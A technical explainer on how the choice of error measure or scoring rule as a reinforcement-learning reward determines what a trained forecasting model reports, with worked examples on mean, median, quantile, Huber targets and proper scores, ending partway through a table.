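# Choosing an accuracy measure as the reward for a forecaster trained by reinforcement learning

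## How a forecaster learns from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a rule turns that output into a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Since about 2025, several research groups have applied this method to forecasting, mostly with large language models. Forecasting suits the method because predictions can eventually be scored against what happened. The designer still has to choose the rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. The usual candidates are squared error, absolute error, the Brier score (the squared difference between a stated probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1) and the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened). All of them favour forecasts close to the truth, but models trained on them can learn to report different things.

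### The task and the forms a forecast can take

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecasting task by an information set and a query. The information set contains everything available strictly before the forecast is made. The query specifies the target, the date or horizon, and the form of the answer. Once the outcome is known, the forecast is scored against it. A forecast is admissible only if it depends on nothing outside the information set. According to the survey, this condition can be broken if the inputs contain later information or if the model's original training data included the outcome.

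A forecaster can be trained on questions whose answers are already public, provided that the supporting news articles all predate the forecast. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that a language model's parameters freeze when its training ends, so any event after the last date in its training data is in the future for that model. They use fixed monthly snapshots of the news rather than online search engines, because publishers update old articles and later events change search rankings.

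The simplest report is one number, such as next month's inflation rate. A forecaster can also report a series of numbers for several dates, such as daily electricity demand over the coming week. Error measures such as mean absolute error and root mean squared error are the usual scores for both. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster reports a probability, which usually gets the Brier or log score. The fullest report is a distribution, which assigns a probability to every value the quantity might take. Distributions over a number are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the entire predicted distribution with the value that occurred. Some reports combine forms, as in the model of Chandak and colleagues, which gives a short answer in words and the probability that the answer is right.

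Most teams take their questions from prediction markets or from the news. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, then added 100,000 machine-written ones. The model was trained on each question once, in date order, because a second pass led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?". *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same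 base model and 7,076 questions built from news. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,028 Polymarket events, posed each at several dates and had the model search for evidence. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system that stores the model's forecasts each evening on about 500 questions about the next day, then adds the rewards and updates the model a day later. Over five days of observation, an average of 36% of the questions were dropped because no answer could be retrieved by then.

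### One training step

The model being trained is a policy, a probability distribution over the forecasts it may produce. A language model given the same question eight times will usually write eight different chains of reasoning, ending in several different forecasts. Each attempt is called a rollout.

One question in the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues is whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or termination of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before 1 March 2026. The model sees news up to 15 January and writes eight rollouts, each ending in a probability. A separate resolver, which never sees the forecasts, determines the answer from later news. The scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and the trainer subtracts the mean reward of the eight to get that rollout's advantage. The update then makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with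 negative advantages less likely. The reasoning gets no separate reward, so every word in a rollout shares the advantage of its final forecast.

The mathematics behind the update is short. Write $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces output $x$, and $r(x)$ for the reward. The aim is to maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\, r(x).$$

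Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x) \,\big].$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $x$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. The trainer can estimate the expectation by sampling outputs and averaging.

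With raw rewards the estimate is very noisy. If every reward is negative, as with negative squared error, each sampled forecast becomes less likely and the good ones merely lose less. Subtracting a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output cures this without biasing the gradient, because $\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)] = b\,\nabla \sum_x \pi_\theta(x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the baseline from the group itself. In its mean-centred form, with $G$ rollouts on one question, the advantage and the estimated gradient are

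$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x_i).$$

The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not quite independent of the output. Ye and colleagues prove that the expected update is exactly $(1 - 1/G)$ times the update without a baseline, where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. With eight rollouts, the average step shrinks by an eighth and keeps the same direction. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though many forecasting teams leave this out. Practical versions also limit how far one update can shift any probability.

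The update points the right way only on average, because the outcome is random. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the correct report is 1/6, but Levy (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that a single step can favour a report of 1. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score. If the die lands on six, a report of 1 earns 0 and a report of 1/6 earns −0.69. On any other face, they earn −1 and −0.03 respectively. Over many rolls, the averages are −0.83 and −0.14, so the correct report scores higher. All rollouts in a group share one outcome, so averaging out this luck requires more questions rather than larger groups.

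Levy measured how much that luck hurts training, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small language model was trained against the true answer, and another against a coin flip weighted by that answer, which always came out as 0 or 100. A third was rewarded only for correct formatting. After 512 examples, the coin-flip copy gave the true answer about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the first copy and roughly 67.5% for the third. Levy then trained forecasters against Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. The experiment is small, and in a later note Levy regrets keeping the division by the standard deviation, which he believes weakened the outcome-based results. Training on outcomes alone does work with far more questions. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues lowered the Brier score (lower is better) from 0.215 to 0.192 with a mean-centred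 version of GRPO.

### The same four forecasts under two measures

The choice of measure affects training through the advantages. Suppose the outcome is 20 and the four rollouts in a group forecast 10, 14, 18 and 40.

| Forecast | Negative squared error | Advantage | Negative absolute error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −100 | +35 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 14 | −36 | +99 | −6 | +3.5 |
| 18 | −4 | +131 | −2 | +7.5 |
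| 40 | −400 | −265 | −20 | −10.5 |
| Mean | −135 | 0 | −9.5 | 0 |

Squared error and absolute error give the same ranking of the forecasts, with 18 best and 40 worst. But the update reinforces the forecast of 10 under squared error and discourages it under absolute error.

The two measures treat the forecast of 10 differently because their baselines differ. A rollout gains weight if its reward beats the group mean. This requires a miss of less than 9.5 under absolute error, or less than about 11.6 under squared error, where the group mean is 135. The forecast of 10 misses by 10, so it gains weight only under squared error. The squared-error threshold is never the stricter one, because the root mean square of a set of errors is at least as large as their mean absolute value. Most of the gap here comes from the single forecast of 40. Without it, the group's mean squared error would be 46.7,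 and both measures would discourage the forecast of 10.

A toy policy shows how the advantages change the probability of each forecast. The policy has four parameters, one per forecast, and obtains probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each forecast starts at 25%, and the gradient step changes its parameter in proportion to its advantage. Under squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of reporting 10 rises to 25.5%, that of 14 to 30.0% and that of 18 to 32.5%, while that of 40 falls to 12.1%. Under absolute error, with a learning rate of 0.1 to offset the smaller advantages, the probability of 10 falls to 24.4%, those of 14 and 18 rise to 26.9% and 29.8%, and that of 40 falls only to 19.0%. A language model has billions of shared parameters, so raising the probability of one forecast also changes the probabilities of nearby forecasts,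 but the advantages enter the gradient step in the same way.

### What separates this from supervised learning

Supervised learning, the usual way to fit a numerical forecaster, differentiates the error itself. The model computes a forecast $f_\theta$ directly, and the gradient of the squared error is $2(f_\theta - y)\nabla f_\theta$, where $y$ is the outcome. If the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 20, the factor $2(f_\theta - y)$ is −20. The negative sign means that the forecast should rise, and the size is how steeply the error falls as the forecast rises, so a single forecast provides both the direction and the slope.

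The REINFORCE gradient does not include the derivative of the error. Suppose a model samples forecasts of 10, 14, 18 and 40, the outcome is 20, and the reward is the negative squared error. The reward of −100 for the forecast of 10 does not show whether the outcome was above or below 10. Training makes 14 and 18 more likely because they scored better than 10 and 40. The exact answer, 20, was not sampled, so it becomes more likely only to the extent that the model's parameters link it to forecasts like 18. Adding 1,000 to every reward changes nothing, because the update depends only on how the rewards compare with each other. If all four forecasts are identical, every advantage is zero and the model does not update, whereas supervised learning would make a large correction if they were far off.

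Ties of this kind are a common problem when the reward is simply right or wrong, since every rollout in a group may fail. Graded scores mostly avoid them. Thinking Machines notes that, for a fixed outcome, any change in the stated probability changes the Brier reward, so different rollouts almost always earn different rewards, and groups of eight were enough.

Language-model forecasters are trained on the poorer signal because the forecast comes at the end of sampled text, often after web searches, and the score cannot be differentiated through the sampled words. The reward may also come from a second model that judges whether two answers match, as in the work of Chandak and colleagues. The case for reinforcement learning is less obvious when the forecaster is purely numerical. In *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues (2026) first fit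 a model of stock returns by supervised learning, then apply GRPO and related algorithms, treating the vector of forecasts as the action. Their general reward is the negative error minus a penalty for violating domain constraints such as risk limits. Supervised learning could have handled the error term by itself, so the argument for reinforcement learning depends largely on the terms the designer adds.

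### Why the policy narrows to one report

Supervised training also leads a language model to reproduce the frequencies in its training data, which reinforcement learning does not. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) observes that supervised training minimises a divergence from the distribution of the training examples. If one example in six reads "yes", a model that fits the examples well will answer "yes" one time in six.

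Expected reward has no such pull. Let $R(x)$ be the average reward of report $x$ over all possible outcomes. The objective for one question is $\sum_x \pi(x) R(x)$, which is linear in the probabilities $\pi(x)$. Moving a tenth of the total probability from a worse report to a better one raises the objective by a tenth of the difference between their average rewards, and moving another tenth raises it by the same amount. The objective can therefore keep rising until all the probability is on the report with the highest $R(x)$, or on several reports if they tie.

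Suppose a quantity will turn out to be 10 or 30 with equal probability, and the reward is negative squared error. A policy that reports 10 half the time and 30 half the time matches the true distribution and earns −200 on average. A policy that always reports 20 earns −100. Training therefore pushes the model towards reporting 20 in every sample, although the outcome will always differ from 20 by 10.

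Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration or a better reward would not prevent this collapse, since it follows from the objective itself. The usual counterweight is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the original one. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, \exp\big(R(x)/\beta\big),$$

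where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. Some spread now survives, but its width depends on $\beta$ and on the starting model. In the example above, if the original model gives equal weight to 10, 20 and 30, a $\beta$ of 50 leaves 79% of the weight on 20 and a $\beta$ of 20 leaves 99%. The uncertainty about the outcome is the same in both cases.

Korbak and colleagues consider the collapse a defect because a general-purpose language model should keep its variety. Someone training a forecaster can reasonably disagree, since a forecaster's purpose is to give one best report per question. Turtel and colleagues (2026) drop the KL penalty entirely, arguing that it would sacrifice forecast quality to keep the model close to the old one. It would be a mistake, though, to sample the trained model repeatedly and treat agreement among the samples as confidence. Real training runs stop well short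 of the optimum, so some disagreement usually remains, but the amount depends on how much training has narrowed the model's outputs as well as on how hard the question is.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found heavy repetition in medical diagnosis when a model trained to give one correct diagnosis was sampled three times per case. The answers had a diversity of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means that all of them differ. A model trained to list three diagnoses in one response reached 1.00, but its reward included a term for distinct answers, so the comparison overstates the effect of listing alone. The spread among human forecasters also needs cautious interpretation. In work by Lahiri and Sheng, cited in *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), it does not capture the uncertainty from future shocks common to all the forecasters.

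A trainer who wants a model to express its uncertainty has to make that uncertainty part of the report. Puri and colleagues have the model attach a probability to each diagnosis on its list. Mantic's model describes a full distribution over when an event will next occur, and the system uses it to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. Samples from such a model can be identical and still express doubt, because each one states its own uncertainty. If the report is a single number, training moves the policy toward the number with the best average score, and that number depends on the error measure.

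## Which number each error measure asks for

The target of an error measure is the number that scores best on average under that measure. Finding it requires the probabilities of the possible outcomes and, usually, a few lines of arithmetic.

A shop sells a spare part for which daily demand is 0 units with probability 0.6, 10 units with probability 0.3 and 100 units with probability 0.1. Nothing distinguishes the days in advance, so a model has to forecast the same number every day. The table gives the average score of five possible forecasts.

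| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantile loss, level 0.8 | Huber loss, threshold 10 | Chance of landing within 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,030 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 110.0 | 60% |
| 4.44 | 934 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 101.1 | 60% |
| 5 | 925 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 101.3 | 90% |
| 10 | 870 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 115.0 | 30% |
| 13 | 861 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 131.4 | 30% |

Lower is better in every column except the last. Each report in the table gets the best possible score under exactly one measure. Five models trained successfully on the same sales records, each with a different measure as its reward, could therefore report five different numbers.

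### Mean, median and quantile

For squared error, the average loss of a report $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mu)^2,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $\mu$ is its mean. The variance, 861 here, is the same for every report, so the best report is the mean, 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 13. At the mean, the errors on the two sides balance. A report of 13 is 13 units too high on 60% of days and 3 units too high on 30%, which contributes 8.7 to the average. It is 87 units too low on the remaining 10%, which also contributes 8.7.

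Under absolute error, the best report depends only on how many days have demand above or below it. Raising the report by one unit adds one unit of error on each day when demand is at or below the report and removes one unit on each day when demand is higher. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds error on 60% of days and removes it on 40%, so the average error grows by 0.2. The best report is therefore 0, the median. If the large orders were for 1,000 units instead of 100, the mean would rise to 103 but the median would stay at 0.

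A model that reports 0 every day may look broken even when no other number has a lower average absolute error. Stephan Kolassa warns of this in his part of the survey *Forecasting* (2020). The median minimizes average absolute error, and he notes that for products that sell only now and then, the median may well be zero, while the mean usually is not.

Quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, puts different prices on reports that are too low and reports that are too high. With a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is

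$$L_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x. \end{cases}$$

Raising the report by one unit now increases the error by $1-\alpha$ on days with lower demand and reduces it by $\alpha$ on days with higher demand. These effects balance at the $\alpha$-quantile, where the probability that demand is at or below the report equals $\alpha$. In the example, the probability of demand at or below 0 is 0.6, and the probability of demand at or below 10 is 0.9. The best report is therefore 10 for any $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9, and 100 for any $\alpha$ above 0.9. When $\alpha$ is exactly 0.6, every number from 0 to 10 is equally good.

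If each unit the shop fails to supply costs it four times as much as each unit left on the shelf, a level of 0.8 matches those costs, and 10 is the cheapest amount to stock. Applying the same four-to-one weighting to squared errors gives a different target, the expectile, which is about 33 here because squaring makes large shortfalls count heavily.

### Huber loss

Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, combines the two basic measures. It is quadratic for errors up to a threshold $a$ and linear beyond it:

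$$h_a(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le a,\\ a|e| - \tfrac12 a^2 & \text{if } |e| > a, \end{cases} \qquad e = x - y.$$

The slope of this function is the error clipped to the range from $-a$ to $a$. The average loss is lowest where the average slope is zero, so the target is the report at which the clipped errors average zero. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls this target the Huber mean.

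With a threshold of 10, suppose that the target lies somewhere between 0 and 10. On a day without sales, the error is $x$. On a 10-unit day it is $x - 10$. On a 100-unit day it is $x - 100$, which clips to −10. The condition is

$$0.6\,x + 0.3\,(x-10) + 0.1\,(-10) = 0,$$

so $0.9x = 4$ and $x \approx 4.44$.

Because of clipping, the target would be 4.44 whether the large orders were for 15 units or 1,000, although their frequency still affects it. Taggart proves more generally that the Huber mean does not depend on changes to the distribution that lie more than the threshold $a$ away from it. He also shows that the Huber mean approaches the median as the threshold shrinks and the mean as it grows. In the demand example, a threshold of 1 gives 0.7 and a threshold of 30 gives 6.7. At thresholds of 87 or more, no error at the optimum exceeds the threshold, so the target is the mean, 13.

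The threshold is a fixed number of units, which is a problem when one model forecasts quantities of different sizes. If a second product had ten times the demand on every kind of day, its mean and median would also be ten times as large. But with the threshold still at 10, its Huber target would be 6.7 instead of 44.4. To get the same kind of forecast for both products, a designer has to scale the threshold with the demand.

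### Tolerance rewards and percentage error

Some rewards are 1 if the forecast lands within a tolerance $c$ of the outcome and 0 otherwise. The average reward of a report is then the probability that the outcome falls in a window of width $2c$ centred on it, so the best report is the centre of the most probable window. With a tolerance of 2 units, any report from 0 to 2 is right on 60% of days, and no other report is right more often. With a tolerance of 5, a report of 5 is right on 90% of days, although demand is never 5. With a tolerance of 50, a report of 50 is always right.

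For continuous quantities in general, no error measure has the mode, the most likely value, as its target, so making the tolerance very small does not produce one. Gneiting left the question open in 2009, and Kolassa's part of *Forecasting* cites a proof from 2014. For quantities that take separate values, such as units sold, a reward for an exact match does favour the most likely value, which is 0 in the demand example.

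Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, so it is undefined on the 60% of days without sales. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) object that commonly used measures give infinite or undefined values in ordinary situations, and they propose dividing by the average error of a naive forecast on past data instead. This avoids the division by zero, but a model trained on the scaled absolute error would still report 0, because dividing every loss by the same constant does not change which report has the lowest average loss.

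Percentage error also biases forecasts downwards when it is defined. Suppose a busier shop sells 100 units on nine days out of ten and 10 units on the tenth. A forecast of 100 is right on nine days but off by 900% on the tenth, for an average error of 90%. A forecast of 10 is off by 90% on nine days and right on the tenth, for a lower average error of 81%. Low forecasts have this advantage because their error can't exceed 100%, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit.

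In general, the forecast that minimises expected percentage error is the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome. In the busier shop, 10 gets a weight of 0.1/10 = 0.010 and 100 gets 0.9/100 = 0.009, so 10 has more than half the total weight and is the median. Gneiting (2009) derives this rule in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* and warns businesses that the measure can lead to severe underforecasts. In three surveys he summarises, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of responding organisations used it.

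### Why "an accurate forecast" is an incomplete request

The theory behind these examples runs in both directions. A designer can start from a measure and work out its target, or start from a target and look for measures that lead to it. In Gneiting's definition, a measure $S$ is consistent for a target $T$ if reporting the target gives the lowest average loss under every distribution $F$ in the class considered:

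$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(T(F), Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\, S(x, Y) \quad \text{for every report } x.$$

An error measure is strictly consistent for a feature of a distribution if no other report does as well on average as the feature's true value. A feature is elicitable if such a measure exists for it.

Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show what happens when the error measure does not match the target. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean for each day. A "pessimist" always reported 0.05, and an "optimist" always reported 5. Under squared error the statistician won with 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, by 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist won when Gneiting divided the absolute error by the forecast.

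The statistician's forecasts were correct, but for a different target from the one being scored. Gneiting added a competitor who had the same knowledge but reported the target of each measure. This competitor's absolute error was 0.86, well below the pessimist's. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, likewise concludes that forecasts of a given feature should be scored only with measures consistent for that feature.

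Gneiting concludes that a request for a point forecast has to specify either the measure or the target. A forecaster asked only for the "best prediction" has to guess what "best" means. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines the target during training, whatever the prompt says, but people who read the forecasts still need to know what that target is. Cazaux and colleagues, for example, define the error part of their reward as an error metric such as absolute or squared error, without naming a target. For stock returns the choice between those two may matter little, because the mean and median of a symmetric distribution are the same, but for the spare part the median is 0 and the mean is 13.

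Squared error is only one of many measures whose target is the mean. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, the measures consistent for the mean are exactly those built from a convex curve $\phi$, meaning one that never falls below its tangents. The loss is the gap, at the outcome, between the curve and the tangent drawn at the report:

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \big[\phi(x) + (y-x)\,\phi'(x)\big].$$

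The average loss of reporting $x$ minus the average loss of reporting the mean $\mu$ is $\phi(\mu) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(\mu - x)$, since the terms in $\phi(Y)$ cancel. This difference is the height of the curve $\phi$ at $\mu$ above its tangent at $x$, which is never negative, so no report has a lower average loss than the mean. Choosing $\phi(t) = t^2$ gives squared error, and $\phi(t) = t\log t$ gives $y\log(y/x) - y + x$, whose average in the demand example is also lowest at 13.

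Measures that share a target have the same ideal report, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, according to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017). Taggart gives an example from forecasts of daily maximum temperatures in Sydney. Meteorologists clearly beat an automated system under Huber loss, but the automated system did better under a second measure with the same target, though not by a statistically significant margin. Because a trained model is always an imperfect forecaster, its designer still has to choose among the measures that share the chosen target.

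Some features have no consistent measure. Kent Osband proved in 1985 that if two distributions share the value of an elicitable feature, every mixture of them must share it too. The variance does not meet this condition. Demand that is certain to be 0 has a variance of zero, as does demand that is certain to be 10, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25. No reward for a single reported number can therefore teach a model to report the variance. But the variance can be calculated from two reported numbers, each with its own squared-error reward. In the spare-part example, the model would learn to report 13 for demand and 1,030 for demand squared, which gives a variance of 1,030 − 13² = 861.

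These targets also depend on each rollout being rewarded separately, which is why the policy narrows to a single report. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reward the group of rollouts as a whole instead. The group's reward is the negative of the average distance between the rollouts and the outcome, plus half the average distance between pairs of rollouts. Each rollout then gets credit for the difference it makes to the group's reward.

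The second term changes the target from a number to a distribution. In the demand example, a policy that always reports 0 earns −13 on average. Another policy produces rollouts of 0, 10 and 100 in the same proportions as demand. Its rollouts are on average 21 from the outcome and 21 from each other. The second term adds half the average distance between rollouts, so in a large group this policy earns −21 + 10.5 = −10.5, which is better than −13. Without that term it would earn −21, which is worse. A user can sample the trained model many times and take the mean, the median or any quantile. Park and colleagues average 32 samples. When they predicted the running times of GPU code, the rank correlation with the true times was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for a model trained on separate squared-error rewards.

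### Whether to limit large errors

A few very large errors can dominate squared error, while absolute error and Huber loss are less sensitive to them. The choice of measure also affects how noisy training is, but even with unlimited data and perfectly stable training, different measures would lead the forecaster to report different numbers.

The case for robust measures is clearest when the large errors come from bad data. Suppose that every 100 in the shop's records is a typing mistake for 10. True demand is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 4. A model trained on the faulty records with squared error predicts 13, while one trained with Huber loss and a threshold of 10 predicts 4.44, much closer to the true mean.

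Now suppose the large orders are real. The records are the same, so the Huber model still predicts 4.44 units a day. A shop that stocked by that forecast would buy about 444 units every hundred days, while its customers would want 1,300 on average. Huber loss makes the model treat a 100-unit order as barely larger than a 10-unit one. The scores are the same whether or not the large orders are real, so the designer has to know where the large values come from.

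Published reasons for choosing a robust loss sometimes don't distinguish faulty data from real extreme values. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) adopts Huber loss because it is more robust than squared error to heavy-tailed errors and local anomalies, and easier to optimise than absolute error. Reducing an anomaly's influence is sensible if it comes from a faulty sensor, but a heavy tail may be a real property of the quantity, and reducing its influence then removes part of what there is to forecast. Where errors in the records can be found and corrected, correcting them is better because it doesn't change what the forecaster is trained to predict.

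A robust measure can also be right for clean data if large errors do little extra harm. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology chose Huber loss for this reason, as Taggart recounts. Its staff believed that the public would rather have five forecasts that are each wrong by 1°C than four perfect ones and one that is wrong by 4°C. They also thought that a 9°C error did hardly more damage to the Bureau's reputation than an 8°C error, so errors of 9°C and 0°C were preferable to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error contradicts the first preference, and squared error contradicts the second. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C is consistent with both. The evidence about public opinion was anecdotal, but the Bureau was right to start from how errors affect the people who use the forecasts.

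Retail forecasting is the best case for a measure aimed at the mean. The M5 competition asked teams to predict 42,840 series of Walmart sales, many with frequent zeros. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that the organisers chose a measure aimed at the mean of each series. Under absolute error, the best forecast for any product that sells on fewer than half of all days would have been zero. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, go further and argue that almost all known measures rank forecasters wrongly on such series. They propose comparing forecasts with the mean of the underlying process instead of each day's sales. That makes sense in a simulation, where the mean is known, but a trainer working with real sales would have to estimate it first.

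A different argument appeals to probability theory. Hodson, in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, holds that neither measure is better in itself and that the choice should follow the distribution of the errors. Suppose that the errors are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-likelihood of $n$ outcomes $y_i$, given forecasts $f_i$, is

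$$\log L = -n\log\sigma - \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)^2.$$

The forecasts appear only in the last term, so the model with the smallest squared error is also the most likely one. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the last term becomes $-\frac{1}{b}\sum|y_i - f_i|$, where $b$ sets the width, and the most likely model is the one with the smallest absolute error. Hodson recalls that when Ronald Fisher proved the advantage of squared error for normal errors in 1920, he let Arthur Eddington add a footnote reporting that absolute error often worked better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

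The argument is sound under its assumptions, but normal and Laplace distributions are both symmetric, so the mean and the median are the same number. The likelihood determines only which measure finds that number more efficiently. With skewed outcomes the two measures lead to different numbers, and the shape of the distribution doesn't determine which one a user needs. Daily rainfall, one of Hodson's examples, is often roughly exponential. The median of an exponential distribution is about 69% of its mean, so a reservoir manager who added up median forecasts would expect nearly a third less water than arrives on average. Hodson limits robust measures such as absolute error to distributions that are symmetric around a common midpoint.

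He also recommends transforming skewed data, for example by taking logarithms of river flows, and then using squared error. The transformation changes which forecast has the lowest expected error. On days when the spare part sells at all, demand is 10 with probability 0.75 and 100 with probability 0.25, so its mean is 32.5. The forecast that minimizes expected squared error on the logarithms is the geometric mean, 17.8.

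*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that mean absolute error suits decision-making better than squared error because it gives a tighter limit on the harm from choosing actions by inaccurate estimates. The error here is the distance between an estimate and an action's true expected value, not between a forecast and a single noisy outcome. To reduce this error, the paper recommends training with log loss, which still has the mean as its target. The argument is therefore about how to weigh errors in estimating the mean, and it gives no reason to report the median.

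If the shop wants the mean but does not want the 100-unit days to dominate training so heavily, it can use Savage's family instead of Huber loss. For a report of 13, squared error is 7,569 on a 100-unit day and 169 on a day without sales, a ratio of about 45 to 1. One member of Savage's family, $y\log(y/x) - y + x$, gives 117 and 13, a ratio of 9 to 1. The best report under this measure is still the mean, 13.

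## How scores for probabilities differ

If a yes-or-no event is scored as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, the mean is the event's probability. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, so a model trained on squared error learns to report the true probability. Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, which is 0 for any event with less than an even chance. A model trained on absolute error will therefore report 0 for an event with a probability of 30% and 1 for one with a probability of 70%.

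### What makes a score proper

Write $p$ for the reported probability, $q$ for the true one and $S(p,y)$ for the reward when the outcome is $y$. The score is proper if no report earns a higher average reward than the truth:

$$q\,S(q,1)+(1-q)\,S(q,0)\;\ge\;q\,S(p,1)+(1-q)\,S(p,0)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

A score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. The same condition applies with more than two outcomes, where $p$ and $q$ are lists of probabilities.

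For the Brier score, the proof is the split of squared error into a variance and a squared distance from the mean. The outcome has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)$, so the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The average Brier score is lowest only when the reported probability equals the event's true probability. For an event with a true probability of 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an average score of 0.21, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 0 gives 0.30.

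Other exponents do not work. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that among the losses $|y-p|^r$, only $r=2$ gives a proper score. For $r$ above 1, setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives the best report:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/(r-1)}.$$

If the true probability is 90% (odds of 9 to 1), cubing the error leads the model to report 75% (3 to 1), while an exponent of 1.5 leads it to report 98.8% (81 to 1). Even with unlimited data, a large exponent makes a forecaster underconfident and a small one makes it overconfident.

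### Four scores and what a wrong report costs

Turtel and colleagues used four kinds of strictly proper score as training rewards in their 2026 study. The table gives the reward for each outcome and the penalty, which is the average reward lost by reporting $p$ when the true probability is $q$. Logarithms are natural, and $n(p)$ stands for $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$.

| Score | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Penalty |
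|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $\log p$ | $\log(1-p)$ | $q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ |
| Brier (negative) | $-(1-p)^2$ | $-p^2$ | $(p-q)^2$ |
| Spherical | $p/n(p)$ | $(1-p)/n(p)$ | $n(q)-\frac{qp+(1-q)(1-p)}{n(p)}$ |
| Beta family | $-\int_p^1(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt$ | $-\int_0^p t\,w(t)\,dt$ | $\int_q^p(t-q)\,w(t)\,dt$ |

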